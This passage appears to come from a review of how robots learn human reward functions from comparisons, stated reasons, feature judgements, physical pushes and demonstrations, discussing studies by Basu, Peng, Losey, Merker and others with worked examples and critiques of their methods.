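To make the noisy users realistic, Basu and colleagues ran a pilot study with a few real people and estimated β from their answers. β was 3.8 for feature answers. For comparisons, it was 1.6 when people answered only comparisons and 5.65 when each comparison came with a feature question. At the motorway passenger's reward gap of 0.32, a user with a β of 1.6 would pick the preferred trajectory 63 per cent of the time, and a user with a β of 5.65 would pick it 86 per cent of the time.

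The follow-up question alone seems unlikely to explain why people did so much better on the question before it. People may look more carefully when they know they will have to give a reason, and participants did report that the feature questions helped them compare. But the two methods also selected different queries. According to the researchers, the options in the rich queries tended to differ on only a few features, which may have made them easier to compare.

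A third possibility is that seeing the list of features helped people decide what they wanted. Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank a plain-language list of features before a series of ordinary comparisons, to make their answers more consistent. If the list is what helps, a robot could get much of the benefit without asking for reasons. Researchers could test this by showing people the same pairs of trajectories with and without the follow-up question.

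It is also unclear which values of β the noisy simulations used. Basu and colleagues say that they followed the pilot in giving the two methods different values for comparisons, but one of their graphs lists 5 for plain comparisons and 2 for rich queries, which reverses the pilot's order. If those values are correct, rich queries did better even though their simulated users compared less reliably. If the values were printed the wrong way round, the simulated users who gave reasons also compared more reliably, so the result doesn't show how much the reasons themselves helped.

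For feature answers, the robot assumed a β of 2.5, well below the pilot's 3.8. Setting β too low is safer than setting it too high. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating people's reliability can badly damage what a robot learns, and recommends fitting β to real data for each type of feedback.

Basu and colleagues tested what happens when the robot misjudges how reliable feature answers are. They kept the robot's assumed reliability at 2.5 and varied the simulated users from guessing at random to always answering correctly. The robot's performance ranged from about the level of plain comparisons, when users guessed, to the level of rich queries with perfect users, so trusting random feature answers seemed to do little harm. But the comparisons in this test were always correct, which probably protected the robot from the bad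 feature answers. A real passenger who can't identify the right feature may well make mistakes in the comparisons too.

Psychologists have long asked whether people can identify the right feature. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found more self-knowledge than is suggested by the influential view that people mostly invent their reasons afterwards. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, that varied on nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute.

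These reports correlated with the weights that best explained the participants' choices, at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the average correlations without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did, so participants were probably drawing on more than a memory of their choices.

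This is encouraging for feature queries, but the task was easier than judging a drive because the experimenters had already broken each home down into attributes. A passenger has to notice the relevant aspects of a moving scene and match them to the engineer's names. Morris and colleagues also found that only 40 per cent of participants weighed all the attributes and added them up, as they would under a linear reward. The rest took shortcuts. "Which feature mattered most?" is an excellent question for someone who decides on a single attribute, but the size of the difference on that feature may matter less to them than it does in the answer model.

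### Letting people say "I don't know"

Sometimes two or three features matter about equally, and the person can't single one out. Basu and colleagues therefore tested letting people skip the feature question. If the person skips it, the robot updates its belief from the comparison alone.

They also built a version in which the robot anticipates skipping when it chooses a query. It predicts a skip whenever the answer model gives every feature a probability within 0.066 of an even split, a margin they took from another pilot study. With seven features, that means every probability lies between about 8 and 21 per cent.

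The simulation used one set of true weights and 100 repetitions. After 40 queries, the results were:

| Version | Probability of the true weights | Probability of weights close to the true ones |
|---|---|---|
| Users must name a feature | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| Users may skip, and the robot doesn't anticipate it | 0.016 | 0.8 or 0.9 (the paper contains both figures) |
| Users may skip, and the robot anticipates it | 0.003 | 0.23 |

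Allowing people to skip helped, presumably because it kept their guesses from affecting the robot's belief. Surprisingly, a robot with a more accurate model of its users learned far less (last row), and did about as well as if it had never asked about features.

Basu and colleagues suspect that the volume removal rule interacts badly with the skipping model, but don't explain how. One possible reason is that the rule favours questions that people can only answer at random. Once the robot avoids queries that it expects people to skip, the highest-scoring ones left may be just past the threshold for skipping. For example, if one feature has a probability of slightly over 21 per cent and the other six share the rest equally, a query can still score 0.93, and the person will answer it almost at random. A robot that doesn't anticipate skipping would ask more questions that people skip, but skipped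 questions do no harm.

Modelling people's indecision can help a robot learn from plain comparisons. *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise* (Holladay, Javdani and colleagues, 2016) uses a model of users' uncertainty both to choose queries and to learn from the answers. In its user study, this method needed fewer queries than methods that forced people to choose, and was almost as accurate.

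Bıyık and colleagues later added an "About Equal" answer to comparisons. It improved learning in their simulations even with volume removal, although information gain worked better still. In their model, the probability that a user says "About Equal" falls gradually as the rewards move apart, starting from 46 per cent for two identical trajectories at the setting they used. The robot treats the answer as evidence that the two rewards are similar. Basu and colleagues discard the equivalent evidence when a user skips, even though "I can't say which feature mattered most" suggests that several features contributed about equally. It would be worth repeating their experiment with information gain and a gradual model of skipping before concluding that a robot shouldn't anticipate "I don't know".

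### Results with real people

The user study had ten participants, all students with at least a year of driving experience. Each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 rich queries, in which they could skip the feature question. The robot learned one reward function from each set. In ten new traffic situations, participants then chose between the two reward functions' best trajectories.

Participants chose the trajectory from the rich queries 74 per cent of the time. They also rated those trajectories significantly higher on all four questions: whether the car drove as they wanted, whether it drove as they expected, whether they would like to ride in it, and whether it had the right balance of safety and efficiency.

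Participants didn't seem to mind the extra question. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of 5.8 to the statement that answering feature queries was useful and 5.9 to the statement that it made the car's workings more transparent. They also found the robot that asked for reasons more intelligent, effective and trustworthy. Some of that trust may come from seeing the feature list, which shows people what the car is measuring.

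The 74 per cent figure is weaker evidence than 100 independent choices would be, because each person's ten choices were all between the same two learned rewards. The study therefore compared only ten pairs of rewards, and a few participants could have got a worse car from the feature queries without changing the overall result much.

The evaluation also favoured rich queries, because the researchers gave both methods the same number of queries rather than the same number of answers. Twenty rich queries can yield 40 answers, while 20 plain comparisons yield only 20. A choice among seven features can also provide up to 2.8 bits of information, while a comparison provides at most one. It is therefore unsurprising that the robot learned more from both kinds of answer together.

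The follow-up may well be a better use of the person's time than another comparison, because the person has already watched both trajectories and only has to pick a feature's name from a list, whereas a new comparison means watching two more. Finding out would require a test against 40 comparisons, or against as many comparisons as people can answer in the same time.

Finally, every trajectory in the test was optimal for some weighting of the same seven features. Participants could show which weighting suited them better, but if they cared about something outside those features, neither trajectory would have been optimized for it. In the dissertation, Basu acknowledges that the features mainly described legal driving, which covers only a small part of what people may want from a car.

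## Is it better to ask about every feature or only the ones a person mentions?

Basu and colleagues let the person name only one feature, but people often have several reasons for a choice. A robot could learn more from the same pair of options by asking which was better on each feature in its list. Or it could ask the person to describe what mattered, and assume that anything they left out didn't matter. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried both approaches in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, though with mushrooms and flights rather than robots.

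### Asking about every feature

In the mushroom task, a person picks the better of two mushrooms and then says which one has the better colour, the better shape, and so on. The reward model has a matching structure:

R = θ₁R₁ + θ₂R₂ + …

Here Rⱼ scores the value of feature j by itself (how good is green?), and θⱼ sets how much that feature counts.

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts people's answers. For a single answer, the loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to it. In the motorway example, the cautious candidate gave the answer "B" a probability of 0.87, so its loss is 0.14. The hurried candidate gave it 0.37, for a loss of 0.99. Peng and colleagues combine two losses of this kind:

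- **Overall loss:** −Σ log P(the option the person chose), where P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the total reward R.
- **Per-feature loss:** −Σ log P(the option the person preferred on feature j), where P comes from the same formula applied to Rⱼ alone. The sum runs over all features as well as all pairs.

The total loss is (1 − w) × overall loss + w × per-feature loss. Peng and colleagues write w as β, but it is unrelated to the rationality coefficient. They tried several values of w and got the best results with 0.5.

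The per-feature loss doesn't include the weight θⱼ, so the robot learns which values a person likes from the per-feature answers and has to learn how much each feature counts from the overall choices. The motorway passenger would answer "A" for speed and "B" for lane-keeping and clearance. These answers don't help the robot tell the cautious passenger from the tidy one, because both want more clearance and better centring and differ only in how much they want each.

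### Learning from what people leave out

When someone says they chose one mushroom over another for its colour and shape, a listener will probably assume that weight was not a reason. Linguists call this a pragmatic inference because it goes beyond the literal words. If the assumption is right, the person would make the same choice with the two mushrooms' weights swapped, so the robot can add the swapped pair to its training data without asking another question. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already used a similar idea with images. Its method blurs the regions that a person's explanation marks as irrelevant and trains the agent to act the same way despite the blurring.

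Peng and colleagues give an example with two features. A person prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) and says that the first feature, perhaps the amount of poison, was the one that mattered. Swapping the second feature's values between the two options produces one new training pair, in which (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1).

The number of new pairs grows quickly with the number of unmentioned features. The robot can swap each one between the two options or leave it alone, so k unmentioned features give 2ᵏ combinations, including the original pair. One unmentioned feature therefore yields 1 new pair, three yield 7, and five yield 31, though some are duplicates if the two options share a value. Peng and colleagues also considered letting unmentioned features take any possible value, which would turn one comparison into 59,049 if there were five such features with three values each. They chose swaps as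 the more cautious method because swaps assume only that the features didn't matter for the values the person saw.

Suppose the motorway passenger picks B and explains, "because of the gap". Speed and lane-keeping are unmentioned, so the robot creates three new pairs and labels B the winner in each:

| Pair | A: speed, lane-keeping, clearance | B: speed, lane-keeping, clearance | B's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
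| Original | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.32 |
| Speed swapped | 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Lane-keeping swapped | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.08 |
| Both swapped | 0.6, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.32 |

All three new labels are correct, even though this passenger also cares about speed and lane-keeping. Clearance contributes 0.32 to the choice, and the other two features cannot cancel that because together they contribute at most 0.24. But suppose the passenger's lane-keeping weight were 0.6 instead of 0.3. Clearance would still be the biggest reason for choosing B, so naming it would be an honest and sensible explanation, but the robot's label in the third row would be wrong because the passenger would prefer A by 0.04.

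The swaps separate the cautious passenger from the tidy one. With β at 5, if the robot treats the new pairs as real answers, its belief that the passenger is cautious rises from 41 to 86 per cent. With Basu and colleagues' answer model, naming clearance raised it to 72 per cent. Some of the extra confidence is unjustified, because the robot has counted one explanation as three more choices.

The robot can learn the wrong weights even from correct labels. In all four pairs the passenger chooses B, which is faster than A twice and slower twice, by the same amount. The speed weight that best fits these pairs is therefore zero, and so is the lane-keeping weight, but the passenger's real weights are 0.4 for speed and 0.3 for lane-keeping. A linear reward has only one weight for speed, so it cannot represent speed being unimportant in one particular choice. The robot will recover the real speed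 weight only if other comparisons show that speed matters.

### Mushrooms and flights

Each mushroom in the simulated task had six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), each with three possible values. Peng and colleagues created six reward functions. All six features mattered in two of them, three features mattered in another two, and only one mattered in the last two. Simulated people answered every question perfectly. The researchers compared plain comparisons, comparisons with per-feature answers, comparisons with swaps, and all three together, and measured how much probability the learned reward gave to the truly best mushroom.

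The full combination learned fastest, and plain comparisons did worst. Per-feature answers and swaps each helped on their own. The combination's advantage was largest when few features mattered, as expected, since a person who cares about only one feature leaves the other five unmentioned.

Swaps also helped when all six features mattered, which is odd because a perfect informant would mention all six, leaving nothing to swap. Peng and colleagues drew the weights from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so perhaps some of the supposedly relevant features had a weight of zero.

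As in Basu and colleagues' study, the methods had the same number of pairs but not the same number of answers. Someone who judges every feature gives seven answers per pair, while someone making a plain comparison gives one. The swaps also had an advantage, because the simulated people listed exactly the features that affected the reward, so they were always indifferent to any feature they left out.

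The flight task tested the method on less tidy descriptions, taken from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022). In that study, pairs of people played a booking game. One player received a reward function that weighted eight features, such as price, number of stops and airline, and had to get the other to book the right flight. Peng and colleagues took 20 of these reward functions with their descriptions, one of which reads "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". They had GPT-4 mark each feature as mentioned or not. The full method again learned faster than plain comparisons.

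In this task, features that a description left out must often have mattered. Each feature's weight was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. If these values were equally likely, about six of the eight features mattered on average, so a description that mentioned two would leave out about four that mattered. The full method probably did well partly because it also had the answers about each feature, so its lead over plain comparisons doesn't show that the swaps helped.

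Some of the swapped flights would also have been impossible. Each airline is a separate yes-or-no feature, so swapping only the "American" entry between an American flight and a Delta flight produces one flight run by both airlines and another run by neither. A linear reward can still score such flights because its inputs are just numbers. Learning from raw images or text is harder because someone has to produce the altered example. Peng and colleagues mention that it is difficult to change only how toxic a text is.

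### What the questions cost people

For their user study, Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people online and divided them into three groups of 12. One group made plain comparisons, another also judged the features, and the third also described what mattered. Everyone answered 30 queries, five for each of the six reward functions, and then rated statements such as "I was frustrated with providing labels." The table compares the other two groups with the group that made plain comparisons:

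| | Judging every feature | Describing what mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to express preferences | Yes (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| More frustrating | Yes (p = 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.19) |
| Took longer | Yes (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |

The rewards learned from the descriptive group's answers were also the most accurate, especially when few features mattered. On this evidence, asking for a description is clearly better, because it takes people less effort and the robot learns more from their answers.

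But the paper is unclear about what the descriptive group did. Its account lists descriptions in addition to comparisons and feature judgements, which would make this the longest of the three tasks. Yet Peng and colleagues explain the result by saying that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them. Participants most likely judged only the features they had mentioned. If they had judged all six and also written a description, they probably wouldn't have found the task easier than people who only judged the features, unless the groups happened to differ.

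With 12 people per group, a test like this will often miss a difference smaller than about one standard deviation. Descriptions may therefore have a moderate downside that the study was too small to detect. The reported statistics also fit a comparison within one group of 12 better than a comparison between two separate groups, so the p-values may be slightly off.

The study may have made judging every feature look worse than it has to be. Each person who judged every feature answered 180 feature questions, 80 of them about features that didn't affect the reward. In the paper's formal definition, a person can call two whole mushrooms equally good but has to prefer one of them on each feature. If the questionnaire followed this definition, many of the questions had no true answer, which would be frustrating. An "it doesn't matter" button might remove much of the difference between the two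 methods.

Participants had learned to read a reward function and calculate how tasty each mushroom was, and they answered according to the function in front of them, not their own tastes. Someone whose function mentioned only smell could write "smell" and correctly leave out the other five features. A passenger has no such list to copy from. The study shows that people can easily report which features a given formula contains, but it provides little evidence about how well they can describe their own reasons.

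### Does silence mean that a feature didn't matter?

Economists face a related problem in surveys where people choose between products or policies, because respondents often ignore some of the attributes. *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) cites a review of 32 articles in which, on average, only 47 per cent of respondents considered every attribute. About 42 per cent ignored at least one attribute other than cost, and 30 per cent ignored cost. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that a feature someone doesn't mention played no part in their choice.

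It is risky to conclude that a feature has zero weight because a person didn't mention it, or even because they said they ignored it. In *Making use of respondent reported processing information to understand attribute importance*, Hess and Hensher (2013) analysed 16 route choices by each of 237 Australian drivers, who then reported which of five attributes, such as toll cost and time in slow traffic, they had ignored. Hess and Hensher's earlier work had shown that people's choices often still depend on attributes they claim to ignore, only less strongly. In the 2013 analysis, the model that gave these attributes zero weight produced the least realistic estimates of what drivers would pay to save time. The best model treated "I ignored it" as a sign of low importance.

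Studies of other choices support this caution. *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments* reports that some people ignored an attribute because they had no preference about it, while others did so to simplify the choice. It concludes that assigning zero impact to ignored attributes is inappropriate. In *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022) used people's choices to infer which attributes they had ignored. They found that people ignored fewer attributes once the model allowed for those who cared only a little about an attribute.

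People also forget things that matter to them. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to list everything relevant to choosing a business school, and then to tick the relevant items on a prepared list. The 62 students with usable answers ticked 13.6 items on average, but had not listed 7.6 of them earlier. Some 71 per cent of these students had missed at least one of their own top five.

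Having more time didn't stop people from missing objectives. In another of Bond and colleagues' studies, 28 students who were choosing a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. They still missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the missed objectives at 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had thought of themselves.

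A passenger who has just watched two short drives has far less to remember than someone choosing a business school, so they will probably forget less. But if the robot assumes that people don't care about the features they leave out, anything they forget becomes false training data. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found that people listed more objectives when they saw the names of categories, or when the researchers warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better. A robot with six or eight features could show the whole list after the person's description and ask whether anything else mattered. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* explains which features to consider before people answer.

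The robot can also be more careful about what it infers from features a person doesn't mention. Lin and colleagues consider a customer who picks an expensive JetBlue flight and asks for "the JetBlue flight". From the choice alone, a robot might conclude that the customer likes expensive flights, but the wording lets it infer that the airline was probably the reason. Peng and colleagues' method would swap the prices and push the price weight towards zero. Lin and colleagues' method leaves the price weight uncertain, since the customer may well prefer cheap flights but care more about the airline. This difference will matter when the customer next chooses between two JetBlue flights.

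Lin and colleagues get this result by modelling how people choose their words. In their model, a speaker wants both to get the right flight now and to reveal preferences that will help with later bookings. The robot then infers which weights would have made the speaker's words likely. On new sets of flights, this method was 12 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than treating the words only as a way to pick out a flight.

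Cruder rules can still be useful. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), people taught a simulated robot which coloured shapes to collect by sending it chat messages. After each message, one version of the robot lowered the weights of all the features the teacher hadn't mentioned. It also treated neutral messages such as "pink circles" as praise. With live teachers, this version achieved 42.8 per cent of the highest possible score. A version that took messages literally achieved 34.7 per cent, and human learners achieved 44.3 per cent. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from each rule. Lowering the weights of unmentioned features was fairly safe in this game because the features were a few shapes and colours that the teacher could see on the screen.

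### Preferences that don't split into features

Both of Peng and colleagues' methods assume that a person's overall preference is a sum of preferences about separate features. The researchers acknowledge that this can fail, and give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no view on how bouncy, large or colourful a ball should be. That person could easily choose between the balls but would have no good answer to "which ball has the better bounciness?" If the robot requires an answer, it will learn a preference that the person doesn't have.

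Driving has a more common version of this problem, in which the value of one feature depends on another. A passenger may want to go fast on an empty road and slowly behind a lorry. Even a consistent passenger will then give opposite answers to "looking only at speed, which was better?" in different traffic. Swapping speeds between two drives causes the same problem, because a speed that was unimportant with a large gap to the vehicle ahead may be frightening with a small one.

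Plain comparisons don't ask people to separate the features, but the problem remains if the robot still fits a linear reward to the answers. An engineer could add a feature that combines speed and clearance, such as the time it would take to reach the car in front, but people may find that feature harder to judge or describe.

### Reasons from simulated robot arms

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* provides a test closer to robotics. It uses simulated robot arms that have to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, so a reward model could learn to look for the colour instead of the size. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each model still preferred the right trajectory:

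| Method, trained on two tasks | Picking up | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparisons | 60% | 82% |
| Adapted version of Peng and colleagues' method | 62% | 80% |
| Strict rule about the unstated part | 82% | 94% |

The poor result in the second row is weak evidence about the original method. These tasks had no hand-designed features, so the researchers converted each reason into a direction in the model's internal representation and added a loss for that direction, but they left out the swaps. The experiment suggests that training on the stated reason is not enough, and that the robot also needs a rule for whatever the person doesn't mention.

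The strict rule is similar to the assumption behind the swaps. It requires everything unrelated to the stated reason to contribute equally to the rewards of both trajectories. This worked well when size was the only reason for every choice. A looser rule requires only that the stated reason separate the two trajectories more than everything else does. It was more accurate in two other tasks, where each choice had several possible reasons and the background colour was misleading. The looser rule scored 79 per cent against the strict rule's 71 for pushing an object, and 90 against 76 for pushing it when there was a wall in the scene.

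The looser rule also suits the motorway passenger better. When the passenger says "because of the gap", clearance probably outweighed the other features, but they may still have had some effect. Both rules still need testing with people, who can forget a reason. The reasons in these experiments came from the simulations' own rewards, so none could be forgotten.

People may also not need to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the training pairs came with a reason, the strict rule's accuracy at picking up the larger cube fell slightly, from 82 to 78 per cent.

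## How can a robot tell which feature a person means or has neglected?

People also teach robots without explaining themselves. Someone who sees a robot arm carrying their coffee too high above the table may push the arm down. Most robot arms give way to a push and then return to their original path, so the person has to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that a push is evidence about what the person wants, and that the robot should change its weights in response.

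A push is as hard to interpret as an unexplained choice between two trajectories. Pressing the arm down may also tilt the cup, and the robot can't tell whether the person wanted the tilt. In a full demonstration, a person concentrating on keeping the cup upright may forget about a laptop on the table, and the robot can't tell whether the person neglected the laptop or considered it unimportant.

### From a push to new weights

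Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe how a robot can learn while the person is still pushing. The robot starts with the trajectory that scores best under its current weights. When it detects a push, it bends this plan in the direction of the force, keeping the start and end fixed, and treats the bent trajectory as a guess at what the person wants. It then updates its weights:

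new θ = old θ + α ΔΦ

Here ΔΦ is the feature values of the bent trajectory minus those of the planned one, and α sets how much a push changes the weights. If the bent trajectory runs closer to the table, the weight on closeness to the table goes up. The robot then replans and carries the cup lower for the rest of the journey.

The formula comes from a probability model in which people push the robot towards trajectories with higher reward but avoid unnecessary effort. The model also includes a prior, the robot's belief before the push, which keeps the weights from moving too far from their starting values.

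Losey and colleagues call this all-at-once learning because it changes the weight of every feature that the push affected. Their alternative, one-at-a-time learning, assumes that the person wants to change only one feature at any given moment. Suppose someone presses the arm down and accidentally tilts the cup a little, and α is 1:

| Feature | Old weight | Change from the push | New weight, all at once | New weight, one at a time |
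|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the table | 0.0 | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Uprightness of the cup | 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Shortness of the path | 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The all-at-once robot now cares less about keeping the cup upright, and the person may have to push again to undo this.

To find the intended feature, the robot should ideally work out how its best trajectory would change if the weight of feature i changed slightly. Call the resulting change in all the features Jᵢ. Someone who wants to correct feature i should push in roughly that direction, so the model says:

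P(ΔΦ | the person means feature i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ · ΔΦ|)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Calculating Jᵢ during a push takes too long, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing one weight changes only its own feature. The rule then simplifies to updating only the feature that changed most. As with comparing weights, this works only if the features share a scale.

The shortcut ignores side effects that the robot could have predicted. For example, moving the arm away from someone's body usually makes the path longer. If path length increases more than distance to the person on the common scale, the robot will conclude that the person wanted a longer path. Basu and colleagues' model of feature answers multiplies each difference by the feature's weight, which would reduce this problem. But the robot can't rely on its weights here, because the push suggests they are wrong.

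### Does it help to learn one feature at a time?

Losey and colleagues first tested the two rules on simulated people who wanted the cup closer to the table. The rules did equally well when the simulated people pushed perfectly. Simulated people who pushed imprecisely, and tended to pull the cup towards their own body, corrected the all-at-once robot for 5.24 time steps on average and the one-at-a-time robot for 3.56. They spent part of the extra time undoing what the all-at-once robot had accidentally learned about distance to the person.

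In an initial study with ten people and a real arm, participants used less force and time with a robot that learned from their pushes than with one that returned to its old path. They rated the learning robot's understanding of their wishes at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other, but didn't find it more predictable. Each task had only one weight to learn, so the study couldn't compare the two rules.

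Twelve people took part in the study. A robot arm carried a cup to a table, and the features of its movement were path length, height above the table and the angle of the cup. The robot started the first task with the wrong weight for height only, and the second with the wrong weights for both height and angle. The researchers showed participants the movement they should teach and told them which rule the robot was using.

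| What the robot had learned | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the true weights | No significant difference | One at a time better (p < 0.0001) |
| Height of its new trajectory | One at a time worse (p < 0.001) | One at a time better (p < 0.0001) |
| Cup angle in its new trajectory | One at a time better | One at a time better |

Surprisingly, a rule designed for changing one feature was worse at changing height when only the height was wrong. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule is more useful when the teaching task is more complex. The rule may also discard useful information. If a push tilts the cup by more than it lowers it, the one-at-a-time robot changes the angle weight and learns nothing about height, while the all-at-once robot still learns something about height from every push. This would also explain why one-at-a-time learning protected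 the angle weight, because the robot ignored small accidental tilts.

One-at-a-time learning led to fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks. Participants also felt that the robot learned more of what they intended (p = 0.031) and that they had less to undo (p < 0.01). But they didn't push for less time or with less force, and there was no significant overall difference in how well the arm carried the cup while they taught it. The benefit would mostly appear the next time the robot did the task.

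The abstract of the original 2018 paper, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI reprinted in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), reported that people who taught one feature at a time performed better, especially when several features had to change. The longer 2021 account supports the benefit for changing several features better than it supports the general claim. It also acknowledges that robots in practice will need more than two or three features, and that people will find some of them less intuitive than the height of a cup.

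### Using more than a single push

Sometimes a person can't fix one feature without temporarily making another worse. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) had nine people redirect two robot arms that were carrying a full bag of groceries to the wrong place. The participants could push only one arm at a time, so the first push always squeezed or stretched the bag, and the second restored its shape. A robot that learns from the first push alone will conclude that the bag's shape doesn't matter. One-at-a-time learning won't necessarily help, because the shape may be the feature that changed most.

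Li and colleagues' method evaluates the pushes together. For each candidate set of weights, it adds up the rewards of the trajectories that the pushes produced, counting recent ones more, and subtracts the person's effort. It then compares this total with the highest possible for the same number of pushes. If the true weights favour an intact bag, a brief squeeze lowers the total, but no other sequence of pushes could have avoided it, so those weights remain plausible.

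The robot had to identify the right weights from three candidates, so guessing would have been right 33 per cent of the time. It succeeded 82 per cent of the time when it considered the whole sequence, 53 per cent when it considered only the final trajectory, and 31 per cent when it treated every push separately. Separate pushes were bound to mislead the robot in this task, so the gap would probably be smaller for a single arm.

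A robot that takes the absence of a push as a sign that it is doing well may be wrong. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), sixty people each supervised an arm as it placed 64 coloured shapes, and could correct it whenever they wanted. People tended to withhold needed corrections when the robot was heading for success only 25 per cent of the time, and were more likely to make unneeded ones when it was heading for success 75 per cent of the time. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They did find that more precise corrections took more physical effort, as models of pushing usually assume.

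The timing of a push is also informative. Wang and Fitzgerald, in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), used 876 corrections by 120 people to learn how good the robot's behaviour seemed from moment to moment, assuming that it had been getting worse just before the person stepped in. This assumption helped predict when people would intervene, while comparing the corrected path with the planned one was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal. A similar method might show which feature was getting worse before a push, though the study didn't test that.

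The simplest way to clarify a push is to speak while pushing. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a driver can nudge the steering wheel and say "Stay away from the cones!" A language model marks the features the words refer to, suggests how much their weights should change, and estimates how clearly the words specify that change. The robot then lets the marked features' weights change freely and holds the others nearly fixed, even if the nudge affected those other features. If the driver only says "Stay away!" near both a cone and a puddle, the model may mark both features and suggest a smaller change. *Masked IRL* (2025) similarly uses a language model to mark which parts of the robot's state an instruction concerns.

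In simulated driving and robot manipulation, QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70 per cent compared with learning from pushes alone or combining pushes and words by simpler rules. Participants in its user studies also found it easier to understand. Its weakness is that it can infer too much from what a person doesn't mention. For example, a driver may deliberately both move away from the cones and change lanes, but mention only the cones. Neither words nor better statistics will help if the person is correcting something that no feature in the list measures.

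### Which features did a demonstration neglect?

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, turn to the forgotten laptop. They call a feature underspecified when it may matter to the person but the demonstrations say little about how to handle it. Their model replaces the single rationality coefficient with a separate β for each feature:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁ + β₂θ₂Φ₂ + …)

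βᵢ measures how consistently the person's demonstrations follow their preference about feature i, and θᵢ is the weight they give that feature. The demonstrations depend only on the product of βᵢ and θᵢ. A person who cares a lot about the laptop (θ = 0.8) but pays little attention to it (β = 0.5) will behave just like one who cares little (θ = 0.1) but pays close attention (β = 4), because both products are 0.4. If β is 0, the robot can't learn anything about the weight from the demonstrations.

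The robot can still notice that a person has neglected a feature. A feature the person controls carefully should be similar across their demonstrations, while one they ignore should vary. Suppose that in five demonstrations the cup's uprightness is 0.96, 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and its distance from the laptop is 0.20, 0.55, 0.35, 0.70 and 0.30. The variances are 0.00025 and 0.041, so the person probably wasn't controlling the distance.

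Some features naturally vary more than others, so the robot needs an expected variance for each one. Merker and colleagues simulated people optimising each subset of the features, and recorded how much each feature varied when people were optimising it and when they weren't. If a variance of 0.041 is four times as likely among people who ignore the laptop as among people who don't, a robot that started with even odds should assign an 80 per cent probability to this person having ignored it.

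The variance alone doesn't show whether the person should have paid attention to the feature. The distance to an apple on the table will also vary, but probably because nobody cares about the apple. Merker and colleagues therefore have a language model remove features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. This prevents pointless questions, but the robot will never ask about a feature that matters to only a few people.

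The test may also miss one kind of neglect that Merker and colleagues mention. If the laptop stands at the edge of the workspace in every demonstration, the distance to it may hardly vary, whatever the person wants. The low variance would make the feature look well taught, although the person never had a chance to teach it.

### Asking for another demonstration

Once the robot has found an underspecified feature, it tells the person which one ("I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations. When learning from the original demonstrations, it assumes a low β on the named feature and a high β on the others. For the new demonstrations, it assumes the reverse. The weight on laptop distance therefore comes mainly from the new demonstrations, and the other weights mainly from the original ones.

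In simulations with an arm carrying coffee, this method usually recovered the true reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features. The exception was height above the table. Trajectories that did well on the other three features also tended to stay near the table, so the robot had little to gain by asking about it.

In the user study, 12 participants guided a real arm by hand, giving three demonstrations for each of two neglected features under three conditions. In the first condition, the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, in the second it first performed the movement it had learned so far (a rollout), and in the third it named the feature. The table shows the change in reward as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst trajectories available for testing.

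| Condition | Change in reward | Workload out of 100 | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

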